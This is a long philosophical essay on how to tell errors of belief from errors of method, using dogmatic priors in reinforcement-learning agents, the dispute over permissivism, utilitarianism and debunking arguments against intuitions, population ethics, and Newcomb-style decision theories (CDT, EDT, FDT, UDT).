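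These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that we should regard them as unnatural. But it is hard to say what a natural prior would be. A universal prior depends on the choice of an abstract computer, because a program that is simple on one computer may be complicated on another. Requiring a computer that is easy to simulate on some reference machine still leaves us to choose the reference machine. We also can't settle the choice by scoring agents across all environments, since we would need a prior to decide how much each environment counts.

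Engineers could also leave the prior alone and make the agent explore. Leike and Hutter discuss a modified agent that sometimes explores for the sake of exploring, and whose average performance approaches the best possible whichever universal prior it starts with. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions another fix, Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. However, Leike and Hutter warn that their explorer must take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If the trap were real, pulling the right lever would be disastrous.

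The agent's mistake lies equally in its dogmatic prior and in its way of learning. The agent has a false opinion about the right lever, and changing that opinion would solve the problem. But gathering evidence differently would also solve it, even with the same prior.

### False beliefs or unusual values

If we can see only what someone chooses, we may not even be able to tell whether she is mistaken about the world. Suppose two neighbours, Anna and Bea, are each deciding whether to buy a flood barrier for the coming year. The table shows how much better or worse off each would consider herself with the barrier than without it.

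| | Anna | Bea |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a flood | 10% | 20% |
| Value of the barrier if there is a flood | +80 | +40 |
| Value of the barrier if there is no flood | −8 | −9 |
| Expected value | 0.1 × 80 − 0.9 × 8 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 9 = 0.8 |

Anna puts the chance of a flood at 10% and Bea puts it at 20%, but Bea cares half as much about what happens in a flood. Bea also gives a dry year 80% instead of Anna's 90%, so to offset this she must care 9/8 as much as Anna about what happens in a dry year. If all her values differ from Anna's in these proportions, multiplying each probability by the corresponding value gives the same result for both women, so they will make the same choice about the barrier and about everything else that depends on the flood.

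We can't tell the two women apart by offering them bets, because winning money in a flood is also worth half as much to Bea. New evidence won't help either. If both women hear a forecast and update by Bayes's rule, they multiply their flood probabilities by the same factor, and likewise their dry-year probabilities, so their choices still match. Even if floods really come one year in ten, which would make Bea's probability wrong, she chooses exactly as a woman with the right probability and different values would.

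The usual way to separate beliefs from values is to assume that some prize, such as £100, is worth the same to a person in every state of the world. We can then work out her probabilities from the bets she accepts. But this is an assumption about her values, and £100 may be worth a different amount to her if her house has flooded. We could ask Bea how likely a flood is, and for most purposes that is enough, but then we rely on what she tells us as well as what she chooses.

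Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed a version of decision theory in which a similar trade appears in a more general form. In their framework, people have preferences about which propositions are true, including propositions about their own acts. Write P(X) for the probability of a proposition and V(X) for how good it would be news to learn that it is true, with V = 0 for a proposition that tells us nothing. We can then replace P and V with

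P′(X) = P(X) × (cV(X) + 1)

V′(X) = V(X) / (cV(X) + 1)

for any number c that keeps the brackets positive, and every preference stays the same.

For example, suppose a man thinks that a good, a middling and a bad outcome are equally likely and values them at 1, 0 and −1. Setting c = 1/2 gives us a second man, an optimist, who assigns them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and values them at 2/3, 0 and −2. The optimist thinks the good outcome is more likely, but he dislikes the bad one three times as much as he likes the good one. The two men rank every combination of the outcomes in the same order. We can't choose the new probabilities as freely here as in the flood example, because the change in each outcome's probability has to depend on how good the outcome is. But we still can't tell from preferences alone which man is which.

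### Whether there is a right prior to depart from

A reasoner can make a mistake about λ only if some values of λ are wrong. The philosopher Roger White argued in 2005 that for any body of evidence there is exactly one rational attitude towards any proposition. Philosophers call this the *uniqueness thesis* and those who deny it *permissivists*.

Titelbaum and Kopec, in *Plausible Permissivism*, defend the permissivist side and explain the dispute in terms of priors. A person's *hypothetical prior* is the prior she would have before any evidence. They treat it as her standards of evidence, because it fixes in advance how she would respond to anything she might learn. On this view it is part of her method, even though we write it as a list of probabilities.

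*Objective Bayesians* think that only one hypothetical prior is rational, and Titelbaum and Kopec cite Carnap's 1950 system as a classic example. *Subjective Bayesians* allow several. Extreme subjective Bayesians allow any prior that obeys the laws of probability, so they can't call even infinite λ irrational. Titelbaum and Kopec quote the philosopher Patrick Suppes on a man who has bought grapes at the same shop fifteen times and never had rotten ones. Suppes thought it would be unreasonable for the man to give rotten grapes a probability of 2/3 the next time, but wasn't prepared to name the best figure. Even a reasoner with infinite λ would give rotten grapes a probability of only 1/2 if she divided grapes into rotten and sound. Moderate subjective Bayesians can agree with Suppes, because they rule out some priors as crazy. Titelbaum and Kopec point out that this is far from ruling out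 all but one.

White asks why people shouldn't switch between attitudes when it suits them, if several are rational. Suppose two women have the same evidence, and one is 60% sure of something while the other is 40% sure, and both are rational. New evidence raises their confidence to 80% and 60%. If 60% is now rational for the second woman, why can't the first ignore the new evidence and stay at 60%? Titelbaum and Kopec reply that the first woman's own prior commits her to 80%, and that permissivists can require each person to stick to one prior without requiring everyone to share it. They admit that some philosophers doubt that anything except the evidence binds a person to her earlier standards, so this reply depends on a requirement that needs its own defence.

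White's other argument concerns how people acquire their standards. He describes a student who has all the evidence on some question but does not know what to make of it. If the student goes to MIT, he will absorb standards by which the evidence supports "yes", and if he goes to Berkeley, standards by which it supports "no". If both sets of standards are rational, he might as well toss a coin now and believe the result. White thinks this is absurd, and that the student should be no more confident after his degree than before. Titelbaum and Kopec deny that permissivists must accept that a coin toss would do as well. They also note that the story is less far-fetched than White supposed, because the philosopher G. A. Cohen described how people of his generation formed opposite views on a question in the philosophy of language at Harvard and at Oxford.

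Richard Feldman, who named the uniqueness thesis, puts the challenge more directly: once people see that others have different starting points, they need a reason to prefer their own. Titelbaum and Kopec offer two answers. People might have reasons that are not evidence, such as their goals, or they might need no reason, because their standards are the point of view from which they judge reasons. Someone with terrible standards could give the second answer too, so a permissivist who relies on it still needs another way to rule those standards out. *On “Epistemic Permissiveness”* also concludes that White's arguments fail, at least against the view that the same evidence could make it rational either to believe something or to believe its opposite.

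Titelbaum uses Goodman's example to argue against uniqueness, the view that evidence supports the same conclusions for everybody. If uniqueness were true, the correct standards would have to favour words like "green" over words like "grue". People could not learn from experience which words to favour, because they would need to know that before they could tell what their experience supported. So they would either know it without any experience or be unable to tell what their evidence supports. Titelbaum finds both options too extreme and rejects uniqueness.

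Greco and Hedden (2016), in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology*, defend uniqueness by asking what people use the word "rational" for. They think it helps people decide whose opinions to defer to and plan what to believe if they learn various things. The word would do neither job well if opposite opinions could both be rational on the same evidence. *New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* objects that permissivists look for single counterexamples and do not explain how far the permission extends. It seems fair to ask for that explanation. A permissivist who accepts λ = 2 and λ = 20 but rejects infinite λ should have something to say about a λ of ten million.

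If White is right, any departure from the one rational prior is an error, however small. On the permissivist view, two people can disagree about an urn without either having made a mistake, although a person who abandons her own prior for no reason has made one. *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* argues that permissivism does not help with many disagreements among philosophers, though it might seem a comforting way to understand them.

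### Putting the four questions to a prior

Suppose an urn is 90% red. One reasoner starts with λ = 200, and another is certain it is half red. The last column is for the agent with the dogmatic prior, in a world where the right lever is harmless and pays more than the left.

| | λ = 200 | Certain that it is half red | Dogmatic prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise or rule? | Either, depending on how she treats other urns | A premise that has the effect of a rule: ignore the draws | A premise about the right lever |
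| Other verdicts that change | Forecasts for this urn, or for everything if it is a habit | All forecasts for this urn | Nearly every choice the agent makes |
| Exposed by own standards? | Yes, with enough draws | Not by Bayes's rule alone | Not while the left lever pays tolerably |
| Removed one verdict at a time? | Yes, if it concerns only this urn | No, she goes back to 50% for the next draw | Yes, if someone makes the agent pull the right lever once and it pays |

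The first column presupposes that λ = 200 was an error. White would have to show that what the reasoner knew before the first draw required a different prior. A moderate permissivist could say that the reasoner started from a reasonable guess and was unlucky with the urn.

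## Accepting utilitarianism

In 1963 the philosopher Richard Brandt complained about an implication of *act utilitarianism*, the view that an act is right if no alternative would produce more welfare. On this view, if a woman hires a boy to mow her lawn and he asks for his money when he has finished, she ought to pay him only if she can't find a better use for the money.

A woman who calls herself a utilitarian may have accepted any of three things: a moral theory, a way of deciding, or a standard for moral argument. Suppose she has promised a boy money that would do more good at a hospital. If she accepts the theory, she believes she ought to send the money to the hospital despite her promise. If she accepts the way of deciding, she works out what else the money could do before she pays him, and does the same before every other choice. If she accepts the standard, she holds that a simple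 general principle outweighs intuitions about cases, so her strong sense that she owes the boy his money doesn't count against the theory.

She can accept any of these without the others. She might believe the theory and still pay the boy without thinking, because people who keep promises out of habit usually do more good than people who calculate. She might have accepted the theory because it fitted her intuitions better than its rivals did. And her standard of argument could lead her to reject utilitarianism, since "never break a promise" is also a simple general principle.

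### The theory and the way of deciding

In *Act-utilitarianism*, Bales (1971) distinguished an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for making decisions. Philosophers now usually call the first a *criterion of rightness* and the second a *decision procedure*. Bales thought that several well-known objections to act utilitarianism failed because the critics had confused the two.

One of these objections is that calculating takes time. If someone stops to compare the benefits of rescuing a drowning man with those of leaving him, the man drowns. Bales (1973) sets out the argument at length in a Polish paper, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*, and also gives a stronger version. Suppose a woman can do either A or B. Calculating which is better is also something she can do, so it is a third option, C. If a utilitarian must calculate before choosing, she must calculate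 whether to do A, B or C. That calculation is a fourth option, and so on without end.

Utilitarians such as J. J. C. Smart replied that people can follow rules of thumb, such as keeping promises, because doing so usually produces good results and saves time. The critics answered that a utilitarian would still have to work out, each time, whether to follow the rule. Bales thinks none of this bears on whether the theory is true. The right acts might be exactly those that produce the most welfare, even if estimating welfare is a hopeless way to find them. As an extreme example, he gives an indisputable statement that nobody could use to make a decision: an act is right if and only if it has the property of rightness.

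Some practical objections bear on the theory itself. Brandt imagined a Frenchman in wartime England, where the government has asked people to save fuel by heating their rooms to no more than 50°F. The Frenchman reasons that most of the English will comply, so heating his own room to 70°F will make him more comfortable and do the war effort no harm. If everybody reasoned like this, the country would lose the war. Bales replies that this shows only that the Frenchman's reasoning is a dangerous way to make decisions. But Brandt also pointed out that if enough other people had their heating on, the war would be lost anyway, and one more warm room would still make no difference. The theory might then approve of what each person did even though together they had caused a disaster. Bales accepts that if the theory does imply this, it has a serious flaw.

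Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, drew the distinction before Bales. He wrote that universal happiness could be the standard of right action without being the best motive for every act. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare divided moral thought into two levels. He thought people should follow simple, firmly held principles in daily life and, when they have time to reflect, use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and settle conflicts between them. In *Motive Utilitarianism*, Adams (1976) pointed out that someone who thinks a perfect person would always want to maximise utility has not tested that motive by its utility. Jeremy Bentham did apply this test, calling motives good or bad only for their effects.

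Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, argues that a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results, need not become a stranger to his own friends and projects. *The Alienation Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes Railton's *sophisticated consequentialist* as committed to living the life that does the most good but not especially concerned to think like a consequentialist. He can visit a friend because he likes her. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, classes the views of Hare and Railton together as *indirect utilitarianism*. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, object that alienation doesn't depend only on motives, because the conditions on which a person keeps up a relationship help determine what kind of relationship it is. If the sophisticated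 consequentialist would drop his friend as soon as doing so did more good, she might reasonably wonder whether he was a friend at all. That would be an objection to the life he leads, and perhaps to the theory, but he would not have miscalculated.

Derek Parfit took the separation further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose that people who believe utilitarianism tend to miscalculate in their own favour, so that the world would go better if everyone believed in keeping promises instead. Then utilitarianism implies that people should try to stop believing it. Parfit called a theory *self-effacing* if it implies that everyone should believe some other theory. He denied that this would show the theory to be false. In his example, Satan arranges for belief in the true moral theory to have bad effects, but the theory is still true.

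A woman could give up utilitarianism for excellent utilitarian reasons. If the theory is true, she would then hold a false view about what makes acts right, and she would have reached it by doing what the theory required. The usefulness of her new belief would give her a reason to acquire it, but would not be evidence that it is true.

### Three mistaken routes to the theory

If utilitarianism is false, people could come to accept it through quite different mistakes. The philosopher H. J. McCloskey described a sheriff who can stop a mob from lynching half a dozen innocent people by framing one innocent man. Utilitarianism might require the sheriff to frame him, and McCloskey thought this was a decisive objection to the theory.

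One utilitarian understands the case and thinks the sheriff should frame the man. She believes that only the amount of welfare matters morally, not who gets it or what anyone did to bring it about. Since we are assuming utilitarianism is false, she has made a moral mistake.

Another utilitarian thinks the case could never arise. He is sure that frame-ups always come to light and destroy people's trust in the courts, so they do more harm than good. If someone convinced him that this one would stay secret, he would drop the theory. He relies on a factual belief about consequences, so if that belief is false, his mistake is factual. Jan Narveson similarly defended act utilitarianism by arguing that it has far fewer counterintuitive implications than its critics suppose.

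A third person agrees that the frame-up would do the most good and has a strong intuition that it would be wrong. She sets the intuition aside because she has read that such reactions come from the emotional parts of the brain. If this is a bad reason, she may have made an error of method. She would accept utilitarianism even with a correct view of the consequences, and on calm reflection she might even admit that its account of what matters seems wrong to her.

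### Debunking an intuition

The last woman relies on a *debunking argument*, an attempt to discredit a belief by explaining where it came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate this with a person who believes baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that someone gave her a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief could still be true, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it.

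The best-known moral examples are about a runaway trolley that is going to kill five people. In one case, you can throw a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, you are on a footbridge beside a very large stranger, and you can stop the trolley only by pushing him in front of it. Most people think you should throw the switch but should not push the stranger. For decades philosophers have looked for a principle that explains the difference. Some proposed that pushing the stranger uses him as a means and throwing the switch doesn't use anyone that way. But most people also approve of throwing the switch when it sends the trolley round a loop, where a stranger's body stops it before it reaches the five, and this uses him as a means too.

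In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) proposes that we stop looking for a moral difference between flipping a switch to divert a trolley from five people to one and pushing a stranger in front of it to save the five. He argues that for most of human evolution, people could injure each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so they evolved a quick emotional reaction against doing so, but no such reaction to flipping a switch. In his view, it makes no moral difference that one way of killing was possible a million years ago and the other has been possible for only two hundred years. If so, we should push the stranger, since one death is a lesser tragedy than five.

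The belief that five deaths are worse than one may also be an intuition. Singer suggests that it is a rational one, like Sidgwick's axiom that one individual's good is no more important, "from the point of view … of the Universe", than another's. He doubts that evolution produced it, because evolution selects for concern for relatives and for people who return favours, and does little to make us care about strangers.

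### What the brain scans found

Singer relies on experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues, who published the first in *An fMRI investigation of emotional engagement in moral judgment* (2001). The researchers suggested that emotion drives typically *deontological* judgements, such as that pushing the stranger would be wrong even to save more lives, while slower reasoning drives typically utilitarian ones. On their account, emotion and reasoning compete when they favour different judgements.

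Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, describes the design. Nine people lay in a scanner that tracks blood flow in the brain and read 53 short problems. Of these, 14 were "personal" moral dilemmas like the footbridge, 19 were "impersonal" ones like the switch, and 20 were not moral at all, such as which way to steer a turnip harvester. After reading each problem, they pressed a button for "appropriate" or "inappropriate". A second experiment with nine other people used a revised set of personal dilemmas. The researchers, who summarized their criterion as "me hurt you", counted a dilemma as personal if the act was likely to cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, other than by deflecting an existing threat onto someone else.

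The personal dilemmas produced more activity in several brain areas that researchers associate with emotion, and the impersonal ones produced more in areas they associate with reasoning. Greene and colleagues (2004) added 32 people in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* and also found that areas involved in abstract reasoning and self-control became active when people faced difficult personal dilemmas.

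The team had also predicted that people who approved of a personal violation would answer more slowly, because they would have to overcome an emotional reaction. In the first study, approving answers to the personal dilemmas took 6.8 seconds on average, and disapproving ones took 5.0 seconds. Singer used this result as evidence that some people had used reasoning to overcome their feelings.

Berker shows that the comparison was invalid because it pooled answers to very different questions. Suppose ten people answer two questions. On the hard one, five approve and five disapprove, and everyone takes seven seconds. On the easy one, all ten disapprove after four seconds. The approving answers then average seven seconds and the disapproving ones five, even though both answers to the hard question took equally long. Greene's personal dilemmas included easy questions, such as whether an architect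 may push an unpleasant boss off a building. When Greene's team later left such cases out, they found no reliable difference in response time.

Berker has other doubts about the experiments. Activity in the posterior cingulate, an area researchers link to emotion, accompanied utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas. The definition of "personal" also fails to pick out the cases where people object to the killing. In Frances Kamm's example, five people are on a giant revolving tray in the path of a trolley. You can push the tray to swing them clear, but it will crush a bystander. This counts as personal ("me hurt you"), yet Kamm thinks it permissible. Greene agreed that the definition was wrong. Berker still thinks the brain activity suggests that something like the two-process theory may be true.

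### Whether the scans count against the intuition

Berker argues that even if the theory is true, it gives us no reason to trust utilitarian intuitions over deontological ones. One could argue that emotions are unreliable, but that needs support, since many philosophers think emotions help people see what matters. One could also argue that deontological intuitions come from *heuristics*, quick mental shortcuts that sometimes go wrong. Singer (2005), in *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism*, claims that understanding the role of heuristics in moral judgement undermines the objection that utilitarianism clashes with intuition. But psychologists can tell when a shortcut in arithmetic goes wrong because they know the right answer, whereas people disagree about the right answer in ethics. Finally, one could argue that evolution produced deontological intuitions, but it presumably also produced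 utilitarian ones, directly or indirectly, along with people's ability to do mathematics.

The argument Berker considers best has two premises. The first is that deontological intuitions respond to whether a harm is up close and personal, and the second is that this is morally irrelevant. Kamm's tray makes the first premise doubtful. The second is a moral judgement that nobody reached by scanning brains, and the argument is just as strong without any mention of the brain. A deontologist can also argue in the same way that utilitarian intuitions ignore something relevant, for instance that the person who dies gets nothing in return for the five who live.

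Singer had conceded that Greene's data alone can't prove a moral view right or wrong, so he and Berker disagree about less than it might seem. Greene (2010) also responded, in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, which he marked as work in progress. Berker allows that brain research can suggest where to look for what triggers an intuition. He seems right that the argument then depends on its moral premise. Some debunking arguments, though, need only a premise that everyone accepts. If people's answers depended on which trolley case they heard first, utilitarians and deontologists alike would have to distrust some of those answers, and a questionnaire would be enough to detect the effect.

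Berker's analysis also helps to sort the mistakes that a reader of this research might make in setting an intuition aside, not all of which are errors of method. If she gives up her intuition about the footbridge because she believes the finding about response times, she has made a factual mistake. If she gives it up because she thinks the closeness of a killing is irrelevant, she relies on a moral premise, and she has made a moral mistake if that premise is false. If she gives it up because she follows a rule that intuitions that come from emotion are not evidence, she has made an error of method. That rule would also require her to disregard her horror at torture.

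Dale and Saad bring up debunking because it bears on AI. Anyone who wants an AI system to act on human values has to ask which of those values would survive debunking arguments. The system might also change its values in response to such an argument, even an unsound one.

### A theory that changes many verdicts at once

In the trolley cases, we compare outcomes for people who already exist. Utilitarians also disagree about how to compare populations of different sizes. In the two populations below, zero stands for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it.

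| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Welfare of each person | 80 | 0.1 |
| Total welfare | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Average welfare | 80 | 0.1 |

On the *total view*, B is better, although everyone in it has a life barely worth living. On the *average view*, A is better. Most people find it hard to believe that B is better, and Parfit called the general form of this claim the Repugnant Conclusion. But the average view has strange results too. If 1,000 people are in misery at −80 each and we add another 1,000 at −10, the average rises from −80 to −45. On the average view, the world has improved, even though we have only added people whose lives are worse than nothing. The total falls from −80,000 to −90,000, so on the total view the world has become worse.

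Suppose two economists agree on all the facts, give the same weight to intuitions and test theories against cases in the same way. One finds the total view slightly more plausible overall, and the other the average view. When the number of people is fixed, they rank outcomes in the same order, because the average is the total divided by that number. When the number can change, they may disagree about whether to subsidise births, whether to settle another planet, and how much it would matter if humanity died out early. For example, suppose a child with a welfare of 60 would be born into a population of 1,000 people whose average welfare is 80, and the birth would affect nobody else. The first economist thinks the birth makes the world better because it raises the total, while the second thinks it makes the world worse because it lowers the average.

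If one person accepts utilitarianism and another rejects it, at least one of them is wrong, and correcting the mistake would change many verdicts. But neither has necessarily made an error of method. A navigator with the wrong figure for the size of the Earth will get every long distance wrong, but he can fix them all by correcting that figure, without learning a new way to navigate. Similarly, a single false moral premise can affect every question about population. So the number of verdicts an error affects is not enough to show that it is an error of method.

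The way each economist treats population B is better evidence. One defender of the total view might say that B does seem worse, count that against his theory, and judge that its rivals have bigger problems. Another might say that it doesn't matter how B seems, and say the same about any other case. They hold the same theory and give the same verdict. But if the theory is false, only the first could find out by meeting enough cases like B, because the second wouldn't count any case against it.

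### The utilitarian's reply

The discussion so far has assumed that accepting utilitarianism is the mistake. A utilitarian can answer that the critics are wrong to reject it, and that their method is bad because they treat strong feelings about cases as data, although people have had strong feelings in favour of many things that their descendants regret. Singer gives the example of Hastings Rashdall, who in 1907 thought he could refute one form of utilitarianism by pointing out that it can't explain the value of sexual purity. Few philosophers would press that objection today. Singer also thinks that many people's intuitions about suicide and euthanasia are left over from a Christianity they no longer believe in.

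The utilitarian can add that philosophers have failed for decades to find a principle that fits everyone's intuitions about trolleys, as one would expect if those intuitions followed no principle. Nobody can picture the million lives in population B, and people may think of a life at 0.1 as miserable, though it is by stipulation worth living. Someone who rejects the total view because of B still has to find a better theory, and the average view requires her to accept the added misery.

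This is a serious reply, since treating intuitions about cases as decisive is also a method and needs a defence. But the utilitarian's own starting points are open to the same suspicion. A critic could say that Sidgwick's axiom appeals to people because Christianity taught for centuries that everyone counts equally before God. Rashdall's failure shows that some intuitions are bad evidence, but the utilitarian needs a reason to think that intuitions about the footbridge and population B are bad evidence too. It would also be odd to trust intuitions about general principles completely while giving no weight to intuitions about cases.

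The table applies the four questions to each candidate for the mistake, including the one the utilitarian suspects her critics of making. The first column is for someone still willing to test the total view against cases.

| | Believing the total view | Calculating welfare before every choice | Ignoring any intuition that comes from emotion | Letting any strong intuition about a case overrule any principle |
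|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise or rule? | Premise | Rule | Rule | Rule |
| Other verdicts that change | Many, about how many people there should be | Many choices, but not the view of what makes them right | Most that conflict with a strong feeling | Any where a principle and an intuition clash |
| Exposed by own standards? | Yes, by enough cases like B | Yes, by adding up what the calculating costs | Perhaps, if her concern for welfare also comes from emotion | Sometimes, when two of her intuitions conflict |
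| Removed one verdict at a time? | Yes, if she is consistent | No, she will calculate again tomorrow | No, she will ignore the next one too | No, the next strong intuition will win as well |

The total view covers every possible pair of populations, so if she becomes convinced that A is better than B, she can't consistently go on believing the total view. If she keeps it and lists A and B as an exception, she has begun to protect it from evidence, and she will need another exception when someone shows her a population of two million.

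## Choosing a decision theory

Like utilitarianism, a decision theory can be a claim about which acts are right, meaning rational, or a set of steps for deciding. Philosophers often compare decision theories using Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist who thought of it. You have two boxes in front of you. One visibly contains $1,000, and the other is closed and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the closed box alone (*one-boxing*) or take both (*two-boxing*). Yesterday a predictor put the million in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. She is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and you know all of this.

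On *evidential decision theory* (EDT), you should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Learning that you had taken one box would make you 99% sure that it held the million, and learning that you had taken both would make you 99% sure that the closed one was empty:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The predictor doesn't have to be this good. EDT favours one-boxing as long as she is right more than 50.05% of the time.

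On *causal decision theory* (CDT), you should choose the act that would cause the best expected outcome. Nothing you do now can change what is in the closed box. If p is the probability that it holds the million, then:

One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever p is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that CDT aims at a good outcome and not merely at signs of one. To see the appeal, suppose that smoking didn't cause cancer, but that a lesion caused both cancer and a tendency to smoke. If a woman who enjoyed smoking lit a cigarette, that would be evidence that she had the lesion, but abstaining would not make her any healthier. EDT seems to advise her to abstain, although its defenders argue that such a case would have to be very unusual.

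Oesterheld (2017) observes in *Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes* that the solution to Newcomb's problem seems obvious to both sides. Huttegger writes in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that the debate continues and that several philosophers now lean towards evidential decision theory.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on AI safety, proposed a third theory, *functional decision theory* (FDT). On FDT, you should ask what would happen if your decision procedure gave one answer or the other. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* illustrates this with a calculator. If you predict that it will show 76 for 34 + 42, your prediction matches its answer because you both did the same addition. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulated your reasoning, your procedure likewise produced both her guess and your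 choice, so you should one-box. The lesion doesn't reason, so on FDT the woman may smoke.

FDT is close to *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed. On UDT, you should work out which policy would have looked best before you learned anything about your situation, and then follow it. That policy can still depend on what you learn. For example, if you don't yet know whether you prefer hummus or avocado, the best policy is to taste both and then eat the one you like.

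If both boxes are transparent and you can see the million, CDT and EDT favour taking both boxes. FDT and UDT still favour leaving the $1,000, because people who would leave it nearly always find the million there.

### A claim about rationality and an algorithm

"CDT" can refer to two things, which need separate names. *R_CDT* is the claim that a decision is rational only if it would cause the largest expected gain in value. *P_CDT* is the procedure of taking only actions that are rational under R_CDT. Utilitarians make the same distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure.

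Suppose an engineer who believes R_CDT builds a robot on Monday. The predictor studies the robot and fills the boxes on Tuesday, and the robot chooses on Wednesday. A robot that follows P_CDT will earn $11,000 on average, and one that always one-boxes will earn $990,000. What the engineer builds on Monday affects what the predictor does on Tuesday, so R_CDT itself implies that he should build the one-boxer. On Wednesday he will watch it leave the extra $1,000 behind, think it acted irrationally, and be glad he built it that way. These judgments are consistent because building the robot and leaving the money are different acts.

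The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar position about people, that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing is irrational. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) suggests applying the causal standard to everything that can be better or worse, including acts, rules and characters. It can then be right to be someone who cooperates with others and also right not to cooperate on a particular occasion.

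An engineer who builds a P_CDT robot because he believes R_CDT has therefore made a mistake by his own theory. MacAskill suspects the opposite confusion in the case for FDT. He finds it odd to treat FDT as a rival to CDT and EDT, because those are theories about which acts are rational, while Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which procedure would earn an agent the most over its lifetime. Some defenders of FDT answer that they do mean it as a theory of which choices are rational, and that they don't much mind what steps an agent uses to reach them.

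For someone designing an AI system, whether R_CDT is true may matter less than one would expect. R_CDT and an updateless criterion both imply that the system should one-box if a predictor is going to study it. They may still differ on how the system should respond to predictions made before it existed, and on whether it should cooperate with similar systems that it can't influence.

### A theory that advises against following it

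Many defenders of FDT think the engineer's position discredits R_CDT. They argue that something is wrong with a theory of rational choice if it recommends that people stop choosing in the way it counts as rational.

Critics also object to the procedure that R_CDT leads people to adopt instead. Suppose a woman who believes R_CDT resolves on Monday to become a one-boxer. If the predictor studies her on Tuesday, she benefits from the resolution. If the predictor studied her on Sunday, the resolution came too late to affect the prediction, and R_CDT implies that she should make an exception and take both boxes. Her procedure therefore treats two otherwise identical predictors differently depending on whether they studied her before or after she changed her mind. Critics call this procedure "son of CDT" and think that anyone willing to adopt it should switch to UDT, which needs no such exception.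 A believer in R_CDT can answer that the date matters because a resolution can affect only what comes after it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe two scenarios in which an agent following CDT voluntarily loses money. In one such case, a seller offers you two closed boxes at $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. She has put $3 into each box she predicted you would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Since she can't have predicted that you would buy both, at least one box contains $3. So for at least one of them you must think the chance of finding $3 is 50% or more, which makes it worth at least $1.50, and CDT favours buying it. But whichever box you buy will contain $3 only a quarter of the time, so on average you pay $1 for 75 cents. You could have kept your dollar by buying neither, and your loss doesn't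 depend on anyone rewarding irrational people.

Parfit argued that a moral theory can be true even if it implies that people should believe another. A believer in R_CDT can say the same about R_CDT, and can add that people can follow a different procedure without ceasing to believe R_CDT. She may still admit that a theory of rationality is somewhat less plausible if rational people would want to be rid of the dispositions that are rational according to the theory. She then has to ask whether the alternatives are any better.

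### Bomb

MacAskill thinks they are worse, and gives this case. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to find out which box you would take. If she predicted Right, she put the bomb in Left, and if she predicted Left, she put nothing there. She made only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying she predicted you would take Right. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from your choice or respond to it.

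CDT and EDT both favour paying the $100. FDT favours taking Left, even though you can see the bomb. The reasoning is easier to follow as a comparison of policies. Someone with a policy of taking Right will almost always pay $100, while someone with a policy of taking Left will almost always find no bomb and pay nothing, with a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. Judged before the prediction, the Left policy is better unless you would pay more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars to avoid that death.

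MacAskill concludes that FDT violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*: if you are certain what situation you are in and what each act will lead to, you should choose the act with the best result. A similar principle is that it can't be rational to do something that will definitely make things worse. For people who accept either principle, violating it may be a stronger objection to FDT than R_CDT's advice to become a one-boxer is to R_CDT.

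The researcher Abram Demski replied that Bomb describes a situation that, by its own figures, almost never happens to people who would take Left. He thinks a decision problem should explain how people get into it, and that we should judge a policy by how well it does across everything that could have happened. On this view, objecting to Left after seeing the bomb is like blaming a gambler for losing a bet that he had only a one in a trillion trillion chance of losing.

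Others object that obeying Guaranteed Payoffs can also be fatal. In a case of Parfit's, a driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to town only if he predicts that the man will pay him once they arrive. Once in town, the man is certain that paying would only leave him poorer, so the principle forbids him to pay. A driver who knows that the man obeys the principle will therefore leave him in the desert. MacAskill can answer that the man should make himself the sort of person who pays, even though paying is irrational when the time comes.

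One commenter on MacAskill's essay, sympathetic to UDT, thought that a version of Bomb does count against it. Suppose the simulated person also saw a bomb. Anyone who sees it then can't be sure she isn't the simulation. If she is, she loses nothing by choosing Left, because she will cease to exist either way. If she is real, Left will kill her. A selfish person should therefore take Right. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Another commenter replied that even this person, before opening her eyes, would want to commit herself to taking Left.

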